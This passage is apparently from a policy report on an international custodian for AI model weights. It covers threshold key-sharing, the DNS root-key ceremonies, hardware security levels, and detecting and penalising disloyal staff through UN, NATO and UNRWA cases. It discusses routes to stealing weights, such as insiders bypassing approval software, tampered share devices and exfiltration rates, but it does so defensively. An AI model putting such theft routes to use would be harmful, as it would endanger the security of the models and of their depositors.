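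A custodian should therefore allow each state only one key-holder. With nine key-holders from nine states, the risk returns to 0.09%, provided the states act independently. Limiting each country's share of the whole staff would not be enough, because four of the key-holders could still come from the same country. If members insist on more key-holders for the largest states, the limit should be two each.

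Allies can defeat even the one-seat rule. If four of the nine states always act together, the risk is 4.1%, the same as when one state has four holders. If five do, the alliance can decrypt whenever it decides to and block every release. The custodian should limit any group of close allies to two or three seats. Deciding who counts as an ally will cause arguments, and alliances change, so the oversight board should review its list of alliances whenever it appoints a key-holder.

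### Choosing between leaks and blocked releases

Raising the threshold makes a leak less likely but a blocked release more likely. With nine holders and a threshold of k, 10 − k refusals are enough to block a release. The table uses 0.1 for both the chance that a state wants a leak and the chance that it wants to block a release.

| Holders needed to decrypt | Refusals that block | One holder from each of nine states: leak / block | Four states with two holders, one with one: leak / block |
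|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5.3% / 0.0003% | 8.1% / 0.05% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.83% / 0.006% | 5.2% / 0.37% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.09% / 0.09% | 0.86% / 0.86% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.006% / 0.83% | 0.37% / 5.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.0003% / 5.3% | 0.05% / 8.1% |

In the last column, raising the threshold from five to six cuts the risk of a leak by more than half but makes a blocked release six times as likely. Four refusals are then enough to block a release, and any two of the larger states can supply them.

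The risk of blocking is probably higher than the table shows, because a key-holder can pass off a refusal as caution. A key-holder who is ill or whose flight is cancelled also blocks the release. The custodian should ask key-holders to check only that the release order is genuine and that the assessors have signed it, which leaves less room for excuses. The assessors should work in mixed teams, because key-holders who do not repeat the assessment will, in good faith, unlock a model for an unsafe data centre if the assessors have approved it.

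A threshold of five seems right for most models, because they lose their value so quickly that a blocked release can do about as much harm as a leak. Six would be reasonable for a model that its developer has never released, because a leak could do more lasting damage.

The custodian must require the same number of key-holders for every operation that decrypts the weights. If it required five for a release but, for convenience, only two for a routine test, two dishonest key-holders could call a test and copy the model.

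### The internet's root-key ceremonies

Since 2010, people from several countries have shared control of the root key of the internet's Domain Name System (DNS). DNS translates names such as un.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Operators sign its records digitally so that computers can detect forgeries, and computers check those signatures through a chain that starts with the single root key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, is responsible for the key through a unit that runs the IANA functions.

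That unit holds a ceremony about four times a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. Each one normally produces three months of signatures. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the key stays inside a tamper-resistant device that never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects interference. Filip, one of the key-holders, notes in his slides that the organisers film every ceremony.

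Two thresholds protect the cryptographic key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outsiders, called crypto officers, to take part before the device will work, and enough of them to stay while it is active. Their cards are kept in safe deposit boxes at the site, and each officer keeps the key to a box. All the cards have the same PIN, which the policy prints in full, so the security comes from the boxes, the safes and the witnesses.

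If the devices fail, staff can restore the root key from encrypted backups. This requires another secret, which a threshold scheme divides among seven other people so that any five can rebuild it. Each of them must prove every year that they still have their share. A custodian should copy this check and do it more often, because it would otherwise learn of missing shares only on the day of a release.

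Each of the two sites has its own seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them by name and country. The eastern site's officers come from Australia, Chile, the Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, the United States and Zimbabwe, and the western site's seven also come from seven countries. The recovery group includes one person from China and two from the United States.

The key management policy does not require this spread. It requires key-holders to come from separate organisations and to have no affiliation with ICANN, its key-operating unit or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. It does not limit how many can share a nationality, so the next round of appointments could produce four Americans without breaking it. A custodian should put such a limit in writing. It should publish only its key-holders' nationalities, because intelligence services would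 know whom to approach if it published names.

Both sites are in the United States, in Virginia and California, so one government could seize both devices. A custodian can avoid this by keeping its encrypted files in two or more countries and making sure that no machine holds a complete key between releases.

The ceremonies also show how an operator behaves when key-holders can't attend. One ceremony in early 2020 finished four days late, and IANA worried that staff might not finish the work before the officers had to fly home (IANA, 2020). Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling to the April ceremony. As ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes, they sent what they held to different ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area and watched online. Seven people on site performed the ceremony and signed nine months of material, so that nobody would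 have to meet again that year.

One option ICANN consulted on was to use the officers' credentials without the officers present, either by having them send their keys or by drilling open their boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. The alternatives were also poor. The last resort in ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* was to stop signing the root altogether.

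IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows drilling, on film, if the crypto officers are unavailable and signatures are about to expire. This keeps the officers from blocking a signing for ever, but it also means they can't prevent one if the operator is determined to go ahead. Their presence makes secret misuse difficult, which is a weaker protection than the three-of-seven rule suggests.

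ICANN can accept this because, if someone stole the root key, it could make another and tell the world to distrust the old one. It switched to a new key on 11 October 2026 and reported four days later that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems were affected. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, adds that the old key will be revoked in January 2027. A custodian can't revoke stolen weights, so its managers should have no drill.

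Illness or a war could still put five key-holders out of reach. The depositor could supply another copy, but the depositor may be the state that has cut the member off. The custodian could instead keep a reserve group of nine people from other states, any seven of whom can rebuild the key. The reserve group would add almost nothing to the risk of a leak. It would help after an accident, but not much against governments that want to block a release, since three refusals would stop it too.

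### Ways around the key-holders

A threshold scheme protects the key only while it is in pieces. To test a deposited model, staff have to decrypt and run it, and during the test the weights are in the machines' memory in usable form. The custodian can reduce this exposure by testing each model thoroughly when it arrives and then keeping it encrypted, but the custodian still has to trust the people and equipment in the test room.

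The custodian can release the weights without exposing them to staff. The key-holders can rebuild the key inside an isolated device, which encrypts it so that only the recipient's machines can decrypt it. The recipient then gets the encrypted weights and the encrypted key. After that, the custodian relies on the recipient's security.

Administrators may also be able to bypass the key-holders. Thiergart and colleagues would allow companies to enforce double approval either by splitting the secret itself or by using software that collects approvals. But approval software protects a machine that already has the key, so an administrator who can change the software may be able to skip the approvals. A custodian should insist on splitting the secret, so that no machine has the key until the holders supply their shares.

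Even then, someone has to build the device that creates the shares and later rebuilds the key. A supplier that tampered with it could obtain the key without recruiting anyone. The custodian should inspect the device as it would any other equipment, keep it offline, let key-holders of several nationalities watch it at work, and wipe it afterwards. When it creates the shares, it should also test several different groups of five to make sure that all the shares work.

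The scheme does not stop an employee from telling her embassy about alarms or votes, and it cannot protect what staff learn from handling a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model, unlike its weights, can't be isolated in one file, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to pass some of them on. The engineers who check deposits will learn some of these methods, so the custodian should ask depositors for no more explanation than the check requires.

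### From RAND's security levels to current hardware

Much of today's vocabulary for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the American research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five security levels. A company at the first level can fend off amateurs. The third level is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and the fifth, SL5, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A custodian would need SL5 from its first day, because those states would be among its members or their rivals.

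AI companies were well short of that when Thiergart (2025) gave an informal estimate in a conference talk, *Security*. She thought most of the leading ones were completing the second level or moving into the third, and a few might have started on the fourth. She also argued that American companies employ too many foreigners in critical technical posts to rely on citizenship. Although these companies answer to one government, they too have to design for a workforce with mixed national ties.

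Thiergart co-leads a task force of company security staff, government specialists and data-centre operators that published the draft SL5 standard in March 2026. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and it covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. The aim is to make SL5 possible for AI companies by 2028 or 2029.

One of these, the weight enclave, would suit a custodian particularly well. Companies would keep the weights in isolated networks, each inside a single building, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days to get out, even if nobody noticed the theft. By then an open-weight model might well have caught up. A company has to balance the limit against the output it needs from its models, and the draft leaves open whether training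 across several sites could continue under it. A custodian mostly stores models, so it could set the limit close to zero and send releases on encrypted drives by courier. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a drive of her own, so the two-person rule has to cover the doors as well as the computers.

Hardware is further behind. Ideally, an AI chip would decrypt the weights only inside itself, block access from the host computer and run only approved code. Staff could then test a model without being able to copy it. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in the chips on sale. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation still depends on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. A custodian's staff would have physical access to the machines for years, so physical attack is the threat it most needs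 to guard against. New protections have to be designed into a chip years before it is made, and a custodian would be too small a customer to have much influence over the design.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this kind of protected computing fourth among the field's most important tasks, ahead of the tamper-proof weight module. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a different approach, in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip and supervises it, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but it calls computing facilities that rival states would all trust "a tall order".

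How far other states can trust the hardware will depend partly on who pays for it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect America's strategic AI assets, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. If it succeeded, a custodian could buy much better equipment than exists today. But Chinese depositors would have to believe that the programme had left no way in for American intelligence, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese programme. The custodian could ask for chip designs that laboratories in both countries can examine. Until such chips exist, it will have to test models in a guarded room, with people of different nationalities watching one another.

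## Detecting disloyal service and acting on it

Dividing control limits what one disloyal employee can do, but the custodian still has to identify that employee. If an accusation made in August 2026 is true, the UN failed to notice a disloyal employee for more than ten years.

Drop Site, an American news outlet, alleges that the head of UNICEF's Washington office gave confidential UN information to Israeli officials in 2014 and 2015, when he worked for the UN Population Fund. Its evidence is hacked emails, according to Xinhua's *UNICEF taking action against staffer over alleged espionage for Israel* (2026).

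### An accusation ten years late

The emails came from the account of Ron Prosor, Israel's ambassador to the UN from 2011 to 2015. Khaberni's *لعينيك فقط* (2026), a Jordanian news site's summary of the investigation, describes several of them. In July 2014, a day after war began in Gaza, the official allegedly sent Israeli officials a letter from the Palestinian president to the UN Secretary-General, along with the unpublished draft of the reply. He allegedly added that he and an unnamed friend were trying to get a mention of rocket fire into the reply. That November he allegedly received a strictly confidential report from the UN's crisis centre and sent it to six Israeli diplomats the next day.

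In February 2015, by the same account, he used his personal email to send two diplomats a summary of the UN human rights chief's private meetings in Washington. The summary mentioned a fear that the human rights office might lose its American funding because Congress was angry about a UN inquiry into the Gaza war. One diplomat replied that he would have to raise the matter with members of Congress without revealing his source. If the emails are genuine, the official both leaked secrets and tried to influence what the UN said.

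The UN did not say whether they were. In the United Nations' *Noon briefing by Farhan Haq, Deputy Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026), Haq said that UNICEF knew of "serious allegations" and was taking appropriate action. The alleged conduct, if it occurred, would breach the official's duties under the Charter. When journalists asked whether the official was still being paid and who was investigating, Haq referred them to UNICEF. Xinhua reported that the official was on administrative leave, but neither its story nor the briefing includes a reply from him or from Israel, or any finding.

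The emails call for caution because they were leaked by Handala, a hacking group that Recorded Future (2026), a security company, describes as a front for Iran's intelligence ministry. Iran would like to embarrass Israel, and a hacker can hide one forged message among thousands of real ones. Some of Handala's material is real. A researcher confirmed that a conversation in a different leak was authentic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Israeli political analyst affected by Iranian-linked cyberattack*. That doesn't authenticate the emails to Prosor, but the UN can check them against its own records, which should show whether the crisis centre issued such a report in November 2014 and who received it.

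The UN apparently learned of the alleged leaks because someone broke into the recipient's mailbox. In the meantime, the official's career continued. *Sadece siz görün* (Dalkılıç, 2026), a Turkish version of Drop Site's article, reports that he later worked on matters closer to Israel's interests. When asked whether the official had been on loan to Sigrid Kaag while she was the UN's Middle East envoy, Haq said he believed that was on the public record.

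National security services can be just as slow to detect disloyal staff. Herman Simm, the Estonian official who guarded NATO secrets, had worked for Russia for about thirteen years when Estonia arrested him in 2008.

Some of Prosor's emails were already public in October 2025, ten months before the accusation, when ScheerPost's *Samantha Power secretly colluded with Israel to enhance UN role* (2025) drew on them. A custodian should search each leaked archive for its own documents and its employees' names as soon as the archive appears. It should treat any match as a reason to check its own records, not as proof.

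### Suspension, dismissal and appeal

An organisation that suspects an employee can investigate her, keep her away from her work and dismiss her. In the UN system, the agency that employs her when the accusation is made leads the investigation. UNICEF is therefore handling a case about conduct at the Population Fund that involves papers from the human rights office and the Secretariat, and its investigators will need records from all three. The public may never see a full account, although the yearly report of UNICEF's audit and investigations office comes with a list of closed cases, as the report for 2025 did (UNICEF, 2026).

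Administrative leave keeps a suspect away from files and witnesses. Under the UN's staff rules it is not a punishment, and it normally comes with full pay, though the UN can withhold pay in exceptional cases. It withheld pay from an employee of its truce observer mission in Jerusalem while it investigated a video filmed in a UN vehicle in Tel Aviv, according to UN Peacekeeping's *The latest vehicle incident*.

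Dismissal needs much stronger grounds. The UN's Appeals Tribunal requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which means the facts must be highly probable. An employee can challenge her dismissal before the UN Dispute Tribunal and then the Appeals Tribunal, but if she wins, the UN can usually choose to pay her compensation instead of taking her back.

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, is an example of an employer that acted before it had the evidence. In January 2024 Israel accused 12 UNRWA employees of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to JNS's *UN investigation says nine UNRWA staffers may have joined in Oct 7*, the UN's internal oversight office began investigating three days after UNRWA received the information, and UNRWA announced at the time that it had already dismissed the accused.

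By April the investigators had closed one of the 12 cases because Israel had provided no evidence, and the UN was planning "corrective administrative action". They had suspended three more because they had too little information (JURIST, *UN spokesperson says one case closed and three suspended*, 2024). By August they had examined 19 people and found evidence that nine may have been involved. UNRWA's head ended those nine contracts "in the interest of the Agency", which requires no finding of guilt. UN News (2024) noted that the information had not been authenticated.

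Waiting also has risks. UNRWA suspended Fatah Sharif, an employee in Lebanon, in March 2024 over alleged links to Hamas, and he was still suspended when he died in an air strike that September. *Top Hamas commander killed in Lebanon was UNRWA employee* (Keaten, 2024) reported UNRWA's confirmation that he had been on its staff. He was accused of belonging to an armed group, not of serving a home state, but UNRWA faced the same problem of having to act on claims from a government with its own interest in the result.

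Suspension was the right first step in Sharif's case and would have been in the other 12. A custodian should also suspend staff on full pay before dismissing them, and it can do so because trained substitutes can cover for its key-holders. But Sharif's suspension lasted six months, so the 60-day limit proposed for a custodian's staff would sometimes be too short. The vetting panel could extend a suspension by 60 days at a time if four of its five members agree that new evidence, and not just a repeated accusation, justifies it.

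An employee can also resign before the investigation ends. The custodian can then do little to penalize her except withhold the year's salary it owes her after she leaves. Her contract should let it hold back that money while an investigation is open and keep it if the panel finds against her.

### Who can prosecute

No international organisation can imprison a spy. The UN can discipline an employee, but it needs a state to bring criminal charges. That state may first have to deal with the employee's functional immunity for official acts.

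Staff immunity exists for the organisation's benefit. Tavadian notes that the employer can waive it, particularly when immunity would impede the course of justice. The UN's convention on immunities requires a waiver in such cases, unless waiving immunity would harm the UN. Passing secrets to an embassy is hardly an official act, so immunity should not cover it anyway. American judges took that view in 1978, when the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, for buying secrets about submarine warfare. A court sentenced each to 50 years in prison, and in April 1979 the United States exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents.

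The United States prosecuted those two because they were after American secrets. Most countries' espionage laws protect the country's own secrets, so they would not cover stolen UN papers. A state could look for another charge, such as acting as an undeclared foreign agent, but it would be using effort and losing goodwill to protect somebody else's documents.

The NATO case of July 2026 shows how well the system can work when everyone involved wants a prosecution. NATO's security services told Belgian prosecutors that they suspected an intern at the alliance's military headquarters in Mons. Police searched her home and workplace on 23 July and detained her the next day, according to the Associated Press' *Intern arrested in Belgium on suspicion of spying inside NATO military headquarters* (2026). Prosecutors said they suspected her of spying for "a third country", which two sources identified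 as China in AsiaOne's *Arrested Canadian Nato intern suspected of spying for China, sources say* (2026). Her arrest does not prove that she is guilty.

NATO noticed this suspect itself, while she was still working there. It could then turn to Belgium, the host country, which is a NATO member and has good reason to protect the alliance's secrets. She is a citizen of Canada, which is also a member. If the suspicion is correct, the country that gained was outside NATO, and the three parties that could help investigate (NATO, Belgium and Canada) were on the same side.

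The country that gains from disloyal service at a weight custodian could well be a member. Suppose a storage engineer gives her home state the layout of the vault and flies home. The custodian dismisses her and waives her immunity. The host country wants to arrest her, but she has left, and many states do not extradite their own citizens. The depositor whose model is at risk has the strongest motive to prosecute but no way to reach her. Her home state could put her on trial, but it has little reason to because it asked her for the layout.

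The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, Europe's nuclear energy community, partly fills this gap. Article 194 obliges staff to keep the community's secrets even after they leave. Each member state must treat a breach as an offence against its own protected secrets, and must prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction who commits one if the European Commission or another affected member state asks it to. A custodian's treaty should copy these rules and add a duty to extradite anyone whom a state does not prosecute within, say, six months.

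A dishonest home state could still hold a sham trial or ignore the request. But the clause would make the home state's inaction a visible breach of the treaty and give the host country a law to use. The custodian's choice of host therefore matters a good deal. A country with competent police, no frontier AI company and no close alliance with a major depositor would be the most likely to make an arrest.

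The host must not be able to arrest staff too easily, or it could detain a key-holder on the morning of a release. The panel should therefore decide within 48 hours of a request whether to waive immunity, and the host should release anyone whose immunity the panel upholds. If the head alone decided, governments would have more reason to pressure the head.

### Finding disloyal staff sooner

A custodian should look for disloyal staff itself rather than rely on an outsider happening to hack the emails that expose them. It has four main ways to do this, and most of the people each one flags will be innocent.

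Suppose 3 of a custodian's 300 employees secretly serve a government, and a monitoring system flags 90% of disloyal employees each year but only 5% of honest ones. It would flag about 2.7 disloyal employees and 14.9 honest ones a year, so about 85% of those flagged would be innocent. A real system would probably be less accurate. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look at the records, and never to a suspension by itself.

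Watching only one nationality would do worse. Suppose 60 of the 300 employees come from the state that the other members fear most, and that 2% of them are disloyal, compared with 1% of everyone else. That makes 1.2 disloyal employees among the 60 and 2.4 among the other 240. The custodian would miss two-thirds of its disloyal employees and treat about 59 honest ones as likely traitors. Some of those 59 would leave, and the rest would have less reason to report anything they noticed.

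The NATO case shows how quickly people draw such conclusions. Belgian prosecutors described the intern as a Canadian of Chinese origin, and Euronews' *Did a Canadian intern of Chinese origin spy on NATO?* (2026) put her origin in its headline. Her origin is no evidence of what she did, but colleagues with similar backgrounds will have to live with the suspicion that mentioning it creates.

**Access logs.** The custodian should record who opens which file, enters which room and asks for which key. Two reviewers of different nationalities, neither from the employee's home state, should look for unexplained patterns, such as a lawyer reading alarm plans. They should see the employee's number and job title, but learn the name and nationality only if both agree that the pattern needs explaining. Reviewers could misuse the logs to learn where the vault is weak, so the custodian has to log their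 searches too.

Logs would have been of limited use in the UNICEF case. They might have shown that the official opened the crisis centre's report, but many other people opened it too, and the UN had no record of what he sent from a personal account. A custodian can require staff to read its most sensitive papers in a room where phones are not allowed. It can also give each reader a copy with slightly different wording, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it. This would not prove that the person leaked it, because a colleague might have stolen the copy.

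The custodian should keep its logs for at least 20 years, even though models lose most of their value within months. An accusation can come a decade after the alleged act, and by then the logs may be the only evidence to support it or clear the accused.

Since the 2000s the UN has required senior officials and staff who handle purchasing to disclose their finances each year. A custodian should ask the same of everyone who works near the weights, and have outsiders check a random sample of the disclosures against bank records. This may catch someone who takes money, but not someone who acts out of patriotism or because an intelligence officer has threatened their family.

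Under the existing proposal, staff would report approaches within two days, which would also give the custodian a list of declared contacts. Reviewers should judge employees by whether they concealed a contact that concerned the custodian's work, not by how many contacts they declared. A count would make some employees look worse than their colleagues only because their countries require them to visit a consulate often, to renew a passport or settle their military service. Because people forget things, staff should be able to correct a declaration within 30 days without penalty.

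**Protected reporting.** Colleagues may notice behaviour that logs can't show, such as a key-holder raising a new doubt each time one particular member is due to receive a model. They will report it only if they trust the people who receive the report. A malicious colleague can abuse the channel, so the person accused should learn of the accusation before anyone acts on it, unless this would let her destroy evidence. Deliberately false reports, but not mistaken ones, should count as misconduct.

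The UN's treatment of Anders Kompass is a warning against mistaking whistleblowing for disloyalty. In July 2014 Kompass, a Swedish director at the UN human rights office, gave French authorities a confidential report on the sexual abuse of children by French soldiers in the Central African Republic. He thought the UN was doing too little to stop the abuse. In 2015 the UN put him on leave for leaking the report, but a tribunal soon ordered it to let him return. The UN's investigators cleared him in January 2016.

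Kompass gave an internal document to a government, as the UNICEF official allegedly did that summer. But Kompass gave France evidence against its own troops so that it would prosecute them, and he told his superior. A rule based only on whether a document had left the building would treat both cases the same. The oversight board can reduce the need for such leaks by dealing quickly with reports of crimes. If it fails to respond within a fixed time, an employee should be able to take evidence of serious harm to an outside authority, but never anything about the weights or how the custodian protects them.

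**Test approaches.** Some police forces test their officers by having someone offer them a bribe. A custodian could have a tester pose as a diplomat and ask an engineer about alarms. The engineer should be judged on whether she reports the conversation, since raising the offer until someone accepts mostly shows that people can be bribed with enough money.

A real spy would probably pass such a test, because she already has a handler and would report a clumsy stranger at once to look loyal. The tests help the other staff. If they know that any approach might be a test, reporting becomes routine, and an honest employee can tell a real diplomat that she has no choice but to report the approach. An employee who fails once should get a warning and more training, because people fail to report out of embarrassment or forgetfulness much more often than out of disloyalty.

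The custodian should randomly choose which employees to test and vary which country the tester claims to represent. Otherwise, nationals of one state will soon notice that they get most of the tests. Intelligence services should not take part in the testing, because they would learn which employees were tempted.

### When a member state is to blame

Dismissing an employee does little to the government that recruited her. It can recruit someone else, and it loses nothing if it never paid her. The custodian therefore needs penalties for states, but international organisations have very rarely penalised states for spying on them or recruiting their staff. The United States, for example, faced no formal penalty for its use of UNSCOM.

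The most common response is publicity. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in their car for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent that had poisoned a former Russian spy in England. The Dutch expelled the four, who had diplomatic passports, and published the evidence that October. The European Union later sanctioned each of them. Russia denied everything and kept its full rights as a member. It kept its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council until November 2023, when it lost an ordinary election held after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

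Even a public accusation of spying sometimes produces only a promise. In 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the National Security Agency had broken into the UN's video conferences. That October the UN said the United States had assured it that its communications "are not and will not be monitored", but the UN's spokesman would not say whether they had been monitored in the past.

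Organisations have suspended members' rights for other offences. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office, after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. The vote shows that an inspectorate can discipline a member, though Syria was poor, isolated and in no position to retaliate.

Israel fared better because the United States backed it. In September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, mainly because Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor the year before. The United States walked out and suspended its payments to the agency. It came back in 1983, after the IAEA confirmed that Israel could take part fully.

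Compensation has at least one clear precedent. In 1948 members of an armed Jewish group murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The International Court of Justice advised in 1949 that the UN could claim damages from a state for harm to its agents, and Israel paid the UN $54,628 in 1950. An organisation could use the same right against a state that corrupted its staff, but it would have to prove the state's involvement, calculate the damages and find a court whose jurisdiction the state accepted.

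Strong states escape penalties for reasons that reinforce one another. The UN General Assembly can suspend a member only if the Security Council has acted against that member and recommends suspension, so each of the five permanent members can veto its own suspension. The UN has never used this power. A large contributor can withhold its money, as the United States did in 1982. An organisation may also need the offender's help, as UNSCOM needed American intelligence, or depend on a rival state's spies for evidence of the offence. Many of the governments that would have to vote on a penalty have themselves spied on international organisations. In 1999 France, Britain and Russia all had intelligence officers among UNSCOM's experts, so none of them had much interest in setting a precedent for punishment.

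A custodian can avoid some of this by fixing the penalties in advance and applying them without a vote once the independent panel makes its finding. The nearest example is Article 19 of the Charter, under which a member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. Even the United States paid enough in late 1999 to keep its vote. But in 1964 the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping, and the Assembly avoided formal votes for almost a whole session so that it would not have to apply the rule to Moscow.

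Some penalties are easier to carry out than others. The panel can publish its findings within 30 days whether or not the state agrees, and the custodian can keep a forfeited deposit if it already holds the money. Taking posts away from the state is harder, because dismissing all its nationals would punish people for their nationality, possibly including whoever reported the breach. The custodian should take away only the state's key-holder seat, for perhaps five years, and move the key-holder to an equivalent job. It can then give the seat to someone from another state and issue new key shares. The offending government cannot stop this change if the other key-holders cooperate.
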